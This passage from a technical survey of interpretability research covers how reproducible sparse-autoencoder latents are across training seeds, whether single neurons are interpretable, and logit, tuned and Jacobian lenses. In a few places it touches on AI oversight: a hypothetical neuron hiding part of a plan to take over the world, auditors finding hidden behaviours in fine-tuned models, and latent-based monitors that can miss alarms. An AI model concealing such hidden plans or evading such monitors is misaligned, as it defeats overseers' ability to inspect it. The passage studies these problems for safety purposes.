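Other latents in the large dictionaries were combinations. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the latent directions, and it split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people and Germany, among others. Sparsity encourages such combinations. Six latents are enough to describe three colours and three shapes, but a dictionary with nine can have one for each coloured shape, such as "blue square", and so use one active latent where the smaller dictionary needs two. Two runs of the larger dictionary could agree perfectly on these nine latents without either having a latent for "blue", so agreement between seeds is always relative to the width the researcher chose.

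### Ninety-six runs of one SAE

A comparison of two runs shows only whether a latent came back once. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each on a billion tokens, with 16,384 latents of which 64 were active per token. Only the initial weights differed. For each latent of one run, they calculated

p̂ = (number of other runs with a match of at least 0.7) / 95.

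The average was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if p̂ was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% unstable, although another table in the paper gives 45% and 8% for the same layer and width. More than a third of the latents fall between the two cut-offs, though the paper describes them as relatively few.

The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, versus 0.44% for the stable ones, and more often concerned spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of unstable latents' labels and 11% of stable latents' labels, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of unstable labels and 32% of stable ones. GPT-5 correctly sorted 88 of 100 latents into stable and unstable using only their labels.

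To compare the importance of stable and unstable latents, Gerasimov and colleagues set randomly chosen latents from each group to zero. They measured how much of the activations' variance the SAE still explained, and how much worse GPT-2 predicted text when the resulting reconstruction replaced its real activations. Because unstable latents are active less often, they removed four for every stable one. Four average unstable latents are active about 1.6 times as often as one stable latent, so this ratio should, if anything, have exaggerated the importance of the unstable group. Even so, removing unstable latents barely changed the explained variance and only modestly affected predictions, while removing far fewer stable latents did much more damage.

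However, both measures are averages over ordinary text, so a latent for a rare but dangerous behaviour would look unimportant on both. Rare features are also the ones that tend not to reappear in a retrained dictionary.

Retraining also reveals a problem that automatic label scores don't detect. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs trained on networks with random weights could get good scores for their automatic labels. Gerasimov and colleagues also found high scores with a randomly initialised GPT-2, but the share of stable latents fell sharply.

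The reappearance rates are probably somewhat too high. In the studies by Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues, every run used the same activations in the same order. Lim and colleagues point out that this probably makes latents easier to match, and none of the three groups tested what happens when the order changes too.

### How much data a reproducible latent needs

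In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The table shows their results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. "Same partner" means that the encoder and decoder matchings agree, and "strict match" also requires both cosines to exceed 0.7.

| Activations | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, strict match | ReLU, strict match |
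|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction quality stabilized much earlier than the latents did. It was only modestly worse than the reference with 5 million activations and very close with 25 million. Yet at 5 million, the BatchTopK SAE shared almost none of the reference SAE's latents. Two-thirds of its latents had a consistent partner in the reference SAE, but the average cosine between decoder directions across all matched pairs was only about 0.45. A good reconstruction score is therefore not evidence that the individual latents have stabilized.

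Even the 29% may overestimate how many features dictionaries trained from different seeds would share, because Ghosh and colleagues did not compare seeds. In two of their three printed examples, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely among thousands of latents unless the runs started from the same weights.

More training data reduces the number of unstable latents but does not eliminate them. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, so something other than too little training must explain the remaining instability.

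### The same plane, different latents

One explanation for why retrained dictionaries find different features is that some features need more than one dimension. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle in a plane of its activation space. Latent activations cannot be negative, so a dictionary needs at least three latents to reach every point in the plane. One run might place them at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both sets cover the plane, but they have no direction in common.

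Both runs exactly reconstruct the point at 30 degrees, one unit from the centre. The first uses 1.15 of its latent at 0 degrees and 0.58 of its latent at 120 degrees, and the second uses 1.15 of its latent at 60 degrees and 0.58 of its latent at 300 degrees. If the data are spread evenly around the circle, the two dictionaries have the same average error and sparsity, so training doesn't favour either. But every latent is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in the other run, so the highest cosine similarity between the two runs' latents is 0.5, and none of them match.

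Both runs have nevertheless found the same plane, and a comparison of subspaces shows this. Let P be the projection onto the plane of the first run, and D′ the matrix whose columns are the latent directions of the second. The share of D′ that lies in the plane is

|P D′|² / |D′|²,

which is 1 here. For a random plane in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, it would average 2/768, or about 0.3%.

The result in this example also depends on the matching rule. Each latent in the second run is the opposite of one in the first, so the two dictionaries would count as identical under a similarity score that ignores signs. Adding latents causes a different error. With four evenly spaced latents per run, each is within 45 degrees of some latent in the other run, whatever the rotation. Their cosine is therefore at least 0.707, so all of them count as reproduced even if the two sets differ.

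The circle of weekdays is a real feature of this kind. Leask and colleagues cite 2024 work by Engels and colleagues in which a group of SAE latents in GPT-2 reproduced the circle. An SAE with seven latents for the weekdays could assign one to each day, which would fix the latents' positions, but a quantity that varies continuously has no such natural set of positions. Bhalla and colleagues made the general argument in 2026. As Gerasimov and colleagues describe it, a concept with several dimensions can have several equally valid sets of latents, so we should expect SAEs trained with different seeds to learn different sets.

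Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this pattern in their 96 runs by measuring how many dimensions the stable and unstable latents fill. They used the effective rank, which counts directions but gives less weight to those that contribute little. In samples of equal size, unstable latents filled 59 to 65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with 80 to 81% for stable ones. The main directions of one run's unstable latents also accounted for the unstable latents in other runs almost as well as for that run's own.

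The subspace is thus much more reproducible than the latents in it. But it has about 450 to 500 effective dimensions, and the measurement does not distinguish between many small subspaces like the one for time of day and one large region with no obvious structure.

A synthetic test shows that the proposed mechanism can produce unstable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues generated activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Across seeds, the SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, while latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. If these latents had only rotated within the plane, they should have reappeared more often, because latents spread around the same plane would usually have a neighbour within 46 degrees. They probably also picked up directions from outside the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues note that the test does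 not prove that all unstable latents in real models arise this way.

Conversely, a latent might appear stable only because the other run has many latents near it. Results from Lim and colleagues give reason to worry about this. They trained SAEs with three seeds on Pythia-70M and tried to predict from one run which latents would reappear in the other two. The best single predictor was crowding, the average cosine similarity between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary. Crowded latents reappeared more often, although Lim and colleagues had expected them to be less stable.

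They therefore compared when the matched latents were active. The activations of a stable latent and its partner had a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. So for the stable latents at least, the second run had found the same feature rather than a neighbouring one.

### The same dictionary, different codes

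Even two runs with identical dictionaries can disagree about which latents are active. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove this with a construction that fits into two dimensions. Take four latents with directions

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.89, 0.45), d₄ = (0.45, 0.89).

The activation (1, 1) equals d₁ + d₂, but up to rounding it also equals 0.75d₃ + 0.75d₄. Both codes use two latents and leave no error, so one encoder could always use the first pair and another the second. A monitor that watches latent 1 would raise an alarm in one run but not the other, even though latent 1 has the same direction in both.

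The remedy comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. A dictionary D has the restricted isometry property if, for every code z with at most k active latents,

(1 − δ)|z|² ≤ |Dz|² ≤ (1 + δ)|z|²

for some small δ. In other words, any small set of latents must be nearly at right angles, so that a code and the vector it produces have about the same length. If D satisfies this for codes with up to 2k active latents and δ below 1, two different codes with k active latents cannot give the same vector. Their difference would be a nonzero code that D sends to zero. In the example above, the difference (1, 1, −0.75, −0.75) is such a code, so the condition fails.

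Nobody can check every possible set of latents in a large dictionary. Nelson and colleagues therefore require the condition only for sets that occur, namely the latents active on one input together with those active on another. They call this the approximate restricted isometry property. For a set S of latents, they measure the violation by

R(S) = average of (λ − 1)²,

where the λ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products between the latents in S. For two latents with cosine c, the eigenvalues are 1 + c and 1 − c, so R is simply c². For larger sets, it is the sum of a latent's squared cosines with all the others, averaged over the latents in the set.

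They prove that two SAEs with this property have nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to the order and sign of the latents, if both reconstruct their inputs well and the latents occur in sufficiently varied combinations. The disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. While formalising the proof with GPT-6 Astra, they found that one of their original assumptions was too weak and replaced it. The guarantee holds only for inputs like those in the training data, and two SAEs could agree without having found the concepts the model uses.

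Their identifiable SAE, or iSAE, changes a TopK SAE in two ways:

- It keeps the k entries that are largest in absolute value, so a latent can be negative. One latent can then represent both a direction and its opposite, where an ordinary SAE often learns two.
- It adds R to the training loss. For each input, it computes R on the 2k latents with the largest readings, because these are the most likely to be confused.

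Another variant, iSAE-ME, replaces the one-step encoder with one that refines the code five times. Code overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either. On synthetic data generated from 4,096 random directions, it was 0.11 for TopK and 0.997 for iSAE-ME.

The results on layer 12 of Pythia-160M, with 4,096 latents and 40 active at a time, were more mixed:

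| SAE | Reconstruction error | Dictionary similarity | Code overlap | Code error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.492 |
| TopK with negative latents | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.212 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.256 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.297 |

An overlap of 0.398 means that about 23 of the 40 active latents agree, and 0.631 means about 31. Most of the improvement came from allowing negative latents. Adding R to the loss then reduced the overlap, although the same change increased overlap in DINOv2, a vision model. On real activations, neither of the two variants was clearly both more accurate and more stable than TopK, although Nelson and colleagues present them that way. The iSAE was more stable but reconstructed worse. iSAE-ME reconstructed better but had slightly less overlap than TopK, though its code values differed less between runs.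 Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation is the remaining obstacle.

### Other ways to make dictionaries more stable

A simpler option is to choose a different type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity.

| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
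|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

In this comparison, each gain in stability comes with some loss in reconstruction. JumpReLU looks like the best compromise, since it has about a third as many unstable latents as TopK and explains almost as much variance. Reducing the number of active latents in TopK from 80 to 32 also cut the unstable share from 11.8% to 5.3%.

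Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. On Pythia-160M, their TopK SAEs had a consistency score of about 0.80, higher than ReLU SAEs. This score is the average absolute cosine over all one-to-one pairs of latents, not the share of latents that matched. The two measures can differ considerably. In Lim and colleagues' SAEs on Pythia-70M, the average best-match cosine was 0.79, but only about 64% of the latents were stable.

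Averaging over all latents also lowers the score of a dictionary with many barely active ones, as Song, Muhamed and colleagues report for the ReLU SAE. They also tuned each type of SAE for consistency. These differences may explain the disagreement, but no study has tested the same dictionaries with both measures. A consistency figure is hard to interpret without the matching rule, the threshold and the treatment of rarely active latents.

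Their synthetic experiments show that a dictionary of the wrong width also causes instability. When an SAE had 160 latents for 80 true features, its latents closely resembled the true features, with an average cosine of 0.95, but agreement between two runs was only 0.77. With spare latents, each run can represent the same feature in a slightly different way. With 80 latents for 800 features, agreement fell to 0.60. Nobody knows the right number of latents for a language model, and a single dictionary may have too many for common features and too few for rare ones.

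Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025, constrain the dictionary by making each latent direction a weighted average of data points. This made dictionaries more stable in vision models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried the method on text activations but could not get competitive reconstruction.

They had more success with pooling, in which they collected the latents of several runs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new SAE from the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often. After brief training on about 2 million tokens, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. Its average label score rose from 0.818 to 0.850, but it did slightly worse on two tests that remove latents to change what a probe detects. Some latents drifted back towards less reproducible directions during training, which suggests that these directions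 help reconstruction.

Pooling requires several full training runs per site, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. Lim and colleagues' predictor takes less compute. It uses six statistics from a single run, including crowding and how strongly a latent is active, to decide which latents to trust. Its AUROC was 0.869 on Pythia-70M, compared with 0.610 for activation frequency alone. Without retraining, it did almost as well on two larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it scored 0.414, worse than chance, until Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to that model, which raised the score to 0.772. They have not tested it on other types of SAE or on models above 410 million parameters.

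### Single latents or subspaces

A latent should be reported individually if it reappears in nearly every run and its match is active on the same tokens. Such a latent supports a specific claim that others can check, and reporting only the subspace around it would discard well-supported information. For these latents, it is enough to report the reappearance rate, the number of seeds and the matching rule.

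When latents do not reappear in other runs, labeling a single direction overstates what was found. If a group of them spans the same small subspace in every run, it is better to report the subspace, along with its dimension and the projection score for other seeds and for random subspaces of the same size. In the circle example, the two runs learn different latents, but any activation has the same position in the plane in both runs. A probe for "morning" trained on the two coordinates of that position would therefore still work after a change of seed, while one that relied on a single latent might not.

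This works only if the subspace is small enough to examine. A plane can be plotted, but the unstable latents in GPT-2 occupy 450 to 500 dimensions, more than half the residual stream, which is too many to interpret as a single object. Gerasimov and colleagues leave recovering individual features within this subspace to future work. Until someone does, many unstable latents are best described as belonging to a reproducible subspace whose individual features are unknown.

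## Whether single neurons are already interpretable

Unlike a dictionary's latents, which change when the dictionary is retrained, neurons are part of the network itself. Everyone who studies the same network therefore has the same units, and using them introduces no reconstruction error. Researchers turned away from neurons because so many seemed polysemantic, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes looking beyond the single neuron as the consensus of the field. Several studies in 2026 have challenged this view for the MLP neurons of language models.

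### How neurons lost favour

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an early image classifier. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues reported in *Zoom In* that it responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They also described a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into several neurons of a later layer that mostly detected dogs. They interpreted this as superposition, with the network storing information about cars in a combination of neurons from which later layers could recover it.

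In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues introduced a more systematic method for language models called sparse probing, which fits a linear probe to only k neurons. They chose the k neurons that best separate texts with a concept from texts without it, fitted a logistic regression to their activations, and lowered k until accuracy dropped. If a probe on one neuron is as accurate as a probe on a hundred, the layer has something close to a dedicated neuron for the concept. They tested more than 100 properties of text in seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to a context, such as French text. The early layers represented many properties, such as common word pairs, through combinations of polysemantic neurons.

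A sparse probe tests whether a neuron is enough to detect a concept, but it can show that the neuron also responds to other things only if the comparison texts include them. For example, if a neuron for French also responds to chemical formulas, its probe can still score perfectly on a dataset without formulas.

The most discouraging result came from OpenAI, also in 2023. GPT-4 wrote labels for the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, and a simulation then predicted each neuron's activations from its label. On a mixture of random passages and passages that activated the neuron strongly, only about 1.7% of the neurons scored above 0.7, a score at which the predictions explain roughly half the variance in activations. On random passages alone, only about 0.2% did. Cammarata, who had started the project, also recalls Anthropic's study of a small one-layer model that year, in which the median neuron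 scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

### Circuits made of neurons

A neuron can be useful without a clear label. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared how many neurons and how many SAE latents a model needs for a task. Their main task was subject-verb agreement, in which Llama 3.1 8B has to continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" instead of "has". They ranked the units by their estimated influence on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the top k as the circuit, and set each of the others to its average activation.

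Let m be the score of the correct verb minus the score of the wrong one, and m₀ its value when every unit is at its average. Then

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m₀) / (m of the full model − m₀).

Completeness is the same fraction as faithfulness, but computed with everything intact except the circuit. Despite its name, it should be low, because a value of 0 means that the rest of the network cannot do the task by itself. If m is 4 for the full model, 3.6 for the circuit alone and 0.2 for the rest of the network, and m₀ is 0, then faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.05.

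Neurons had done badly in earlier comparisons, which Arora and colleagues attribute partly to using the MLP's output, where the second matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Using the activations before that matrix, where each coordinate is one neuron, made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

The other choice was how to estimate influence. The usual technique, integrated gradients, moves an activation in small steps from its value in one sentence to its value in the other and averages the gradients along the way. It is noisy in deep networks and took ten backward passes here. Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP, which needs one:

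influence of neuron v = (v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v.

x is the sentence, and x′ is the same sentence with the subject's number changed. The gradient comes from a copy of the model with its nonlinear steps linearized around x. With this ranking, about 200 of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on held-out sentences. SAEs trained on the MLP outputs did no better at that size, and experiments on two Gemma 2 models supported this conclusion.

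They then traced the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" through the instruction-tuned version of the model. They found 257 influential neurons, picked by hand 23 with particularly meaningful labels, and sorted those into six groups. Strengthening or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of a set of 50 such questions, rescaling just one neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

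These results remove one of the main arguments for SAEs, that neurons are too numerous and diffuse to trace, but they do not establish that each neuron has one meaning. A neuron in the agreement circuit may do something different in code, and 234 of the 257 neurons in the Texas circuit fall outside the six groups. Arora and colleagues list the size of the circuits and the quality of the labels as limitations.

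### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

Cammarata published his essay on 15 October 2026. He presents it as a working hypothesis and reinterprets much of the evidence he had helped to collect. When he looked again at the images that activate the cat-and-car neuron, he saw that cat faces and car fronts share a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes push its activation the other way. Anyone can find something in common between two sets of pictures after the fact, so the response to flames makes the V-shape description harder to dismiss.

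He also reinterprets the car-and-dog circuit. If the network had stored the car among the dog neurons, some later neuron should read out that combination, and he reports that none does. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

His alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one concept and adds others during training, each related to what was there before. Under superposition, which concepts share a neuron is more or less arbitrary. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call it polysemantic, although each step makes sense.

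Cammarata also updated InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were in the updated one. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had neurons for broader categories, such as a single neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car. Superposition would have predicted more arbitrary mixtures in the smaller networks.

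This is good evidence about one family of image models. It does not rule out superposition in language models, and a dense layer can compress a wider one. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trained 1,024 ordinary neurons to imitate a layer of 8,192 sparse ones and reached a normalised squared error of only 0.078. However, Barez and colleagues point out that dictionary learning can find interpretable features even without superposition, so the success of SAEs is weaker evidence for superposition than it may seem.

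### Neuron poles and the audit of Qwen3-32B

For language models, Cammarata counts neuron poles instead of neurons. Most recent models use gated MLPs, in which the activation of a neuron is a product,

a = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h),

where h is the vector that enters the MLP and g and u are two learned vectors. SiLU is a smooth function that passes large positive values and nearly blocks negative ones, so the first factor acts as a gate. The second can have either sign. The neuron then adds a·w to the residual stream, with a fixed vector w. A strongly positive activation adds w and a strongly negative one subtracts it, often in different kinds of text. Each sign of the activation is a pole.

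In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles had one main job, including many that also had minor uses close to the main one. About 7% had two related jobs, and he could not yet explain the other 2 to 4%. He notes that the figures depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* is weakly active on stories about other voyages and on steam engines. He also examined smaller samples more closely, considering only strong activations, and found that about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

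Counting poles makes the result look better than counting neurons would. If a neuron detected cookery when positive and contract law when negative, it would count as two clean poles. If 90% of poles were clean and a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would be clean at both poles.

The essay also reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, and promises the details in a companion paper. That paper appeared on 10 November, but the model it studies is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report three main results:

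- The model needs few of its neurons at a time. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in its expert layers, separately for each input, raised the prediction loss by 2.9%.
- Most neurons have a single "mode", or one that matters far more than the others. A mode is a group of contexts in which the neuron receives its input from similar neurons and passes its output to similar ones.
- A model that had only a neuron's description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, compared with random text. It could also predict strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of the real activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

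The third result is a real prediction test, which the essay lacked, but random text is an easy comparison. Suppose a neuron fires in 1% of passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. In ordinary text, only about 16% of the passages the judge flags would be correct, because passages where the neuron doesn't fire are 99 times as common and the judge wrongly flags 5% of them. Testing whether a neuron responds to the *Titanic* or to shipwrecks in general would also require comparison texts about other shipwrecks. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic and that descriptions are most precise where activations are strongest.

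### Does the sparsity hold in other models?

The experts in that second model are separate groups of neurons, and a router sends each token to a few of these groups. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that neurons in such mixture-of-experts models were significantly less polysemantic than those in dense models, where every token passes through every neuron. Cammarata's impression was that the two kinds are roughly similar.

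inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, examined one possible reason for the difference. Expert neurons look unusually selective on the tokens that the router sends them, but those tokens already resemble one another. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of the apparent cleanness there came from the sorting. The check does not yet cover the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

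The same study measured sparsity in 23 open models, again allowing a 2.9% rise in loss. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number needed per token also rose with size in the three other dense families, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the share under the original rule is about 18% when the count includes an always-on expert that Tigges and colleagues left out. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share to 12%.

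So larger models use a smaller fraction of their neurons on each token, but explaining what they do on one token involves more neurons. Even if all 286,000 had perfect labels, the list would be too long for anyone to read. We would still need a way to select or group the neurons that matter for a particular question.

### What counts as one job

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. For example, a person who learns that a neuron responds to "iy" would not guess that it also responds to "do it yourself". Knowing how the neuron developed explains this mixture but doesn't make the neuron easy to use.

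Cammarata replies that the exact percentage matters less than why things share a neuron. If they are always related in some way, a researcher who keeps looking can expect to find the relation. He describes a neuron in a frontier model that seemed to respond to an arbitrary mixture of "pr", encoded web addresses and some Bengali. Decoding the addresses and translating the Bengali produced more "pr" words. But someone who searches hard enough can find a relation between almost any two things, and the hypothesis is hard to refute if every failure counts as an explanation not yet found.

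A more substantial reply looks at how neurons affect the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active on questions about a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel. The inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron raises the probability of "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. Its existing automatic label, based on the texts that activate it, does not mention the name.

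A neuron can only add multiples of one fixed vector, so its output must be somewhat consistent. That vector could still mix unrelated concepts, but Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is the best answer so far to the charge of looseness, but it concerns only a neuron's output. Someone who wants to use a neuron as a detector needs to know when it fires, and for that purpose the "John" neuron is as ambiguous as before.

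*Neurons Speak in Ranges* gives reason to doubt that single neurons are already interpretable. In several language models, even the neurons most strongly associated with one concept consistently responded to others too. Different concepts tended to activate the same neuron at different strengths, with little overlap. A neuron might therefore represent one concept at a strength of 8 and another at 3, and a study that looked only at strong activations would miss the second.

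### From 1.7% to 90%

Press reports compare the 1.7% figure from 2023 with the 90% figure from 2026, but Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his newsletter, thezvi, that the two are not directly comparable. The first is the share of neurons whose label predicted their activations well enough to pass a numerical threshold. The second is an estimate of the share of poles that have one main job. The figures also come from different models.

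According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata re-examined GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error is about 4 percentage points. GPT-2 XL has not changed since 2023, so the whole increase from 1.7% must come from better tools or an easier criterion. Scoring the new labels with the 2023 simulation measure would separate the two.

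### Many clear parts and an unclear whole

Nanda's second objection would apply even if every neuron had a clear main function. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that we might understand some of what a neuron does but be unable to guarantee that we understand all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center has put the share of what happens inside leading models that anyone understands at under 0.01%. That is much less than the essay's percentages suggest.

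Cammarata argues that neurons get easier to understand as more of them are explained, as in a crossword, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can be doing. If the neuron for pointed objects had a secret use, other neurons would have to read it, and those would have labels of their own. This is a plausible research strategy, but it rests on a hope about what will hold once all the neurons are explained, and it guarantees nothing before then. The same objection applies to SAEs, since a combination of latents could hide a plan just as well, and the dictionary also leaves out part of the activation.

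Many practical uses don't require a complete account. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without training anything. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with them worked about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They are therefore worth trying first when labels are scarce.

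### A test that would decide

The dispute is largely about weak activations, where common measures can hide how badly a description fails. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on 10 tokens about the *Titanic* and a random value between −1 and 1 on 990 others. The description "the *Titanic*" predicts the activations in the first group perfectly and those in the second not at all. It still explains 75% of the variance, a correlation of 0.87, which would have easily passed the 2023 threshold. Yet 83% of the neuron's total absolute activation comes from tokens the description does not cover.

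A decisive test would therefore require blind predictions over the whole range of activations. It would use neurons drawn at random from every layer of several models. An agent would describe both poles of each neuron from one body of text, and a second model, given only this description, would predict the neuron's activations on new text. The tokens should come in equal numbers from each band of activation strength, and each band should be scored separately, so that success on strong activations cannot compensate for failure on weak ones.

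The choice of text matters too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests trying nonsense, system prompts, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. These are closer to the situations where a safety team would need the descriptions.

The scores need a baseline, and random directions in the same layer are the natural choice, as in Bau and colleagues' rotation experiment. If recursive generalization is right, a neuron's weak activations should mostly occur on related material, as with the *Titanic* neuron and steam engines, and a good description should predict them better than it would a random direction's. If neurons instead represent several unrelated features, that advantage should disappear in the weak activation bands. One could also replace all the neurons'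 activations with the predictions at once and measure the rise in loss. This would address Nanda's second objection more directly, because small errors that are harmless in one neuron may add up over hundreds of thousands.

Nobody has published such a test. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the 90% claim. The nearest result so far is the companion paper's 73%, but it applies to strong activations.

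## Translating activations into words

A neuron or an SAE latent has no label, so someone has to infer one from the texts that activate it. Some methods instead turn an activation directly into words. The simplest, called lenses, rank the words in the model's vocabulary. Newer methods train a second language model to describe the activation in sentences, which can express more than a list of words but can also be false.

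### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens takes the vector h from an earlier layer and puts it straight through the model's last step, normalisation and the unembedding matrix W_U:

softmax(W_U · norm(h)).

The logit lens gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing to the residual stream. It is informative only if directions mean the same in the middle of the network as at the end, and often they don't. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and the unembedding vector is (1, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1) for "the". If an early layer represents a spider as (0, 1) and later layers turn this into (1, 0), the logit lens returns "the" at the early layer.

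The tuned lens adds a linear map and an offset at each layer, both trained to make the readout match the model's final prediction. This can hide the model's intermediate steps. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compared lenses on a prompt that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could answer with "red" only by first identifying Mars. From layer 38 onwards, on a scale where 100 is the last layer, the tuned lens returned "red" instead of "Mars". In the earliest layers, nearly all of its advantage over the logit lens came from the offset, which is the same for every input. A tuned lens can therefore predict well from an early layer without relying on the activation.

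### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, replaced the trained correction with a measured one. A small change to the vector at layer ℓ and position t alters the final vectors at that position and at later ones. For very small changes the relation is linear, and a matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. The Jacobian lens uses the average of this matrix,

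J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,

over many texts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. The readout is

softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)).

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. In the two-dimensional example, J_ℓ would swap the coordinates and the J-lens would return "spider". Each row of W_U J_ℓ is one token's J-lens vector, a direction at layer ℓ. The vector for "spider" is (0, 1), which is the direction the early layer uses for that token.

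Averaging the Jacobian over many texts separates a general disposition to say a word from the use of a concept in one context. Suppose moving an activation along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.2 in every text, and raises the score of "eight" by 2 in only one text out of a thousand, a question about how many legs a spider has. The Jacobian of that text alone would rank "eight" first. Averaged over all thousand texts, the effect on "eight" is 0.002, a hundredth of the effect on "spider". Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, regard this averaging as the core of the method.

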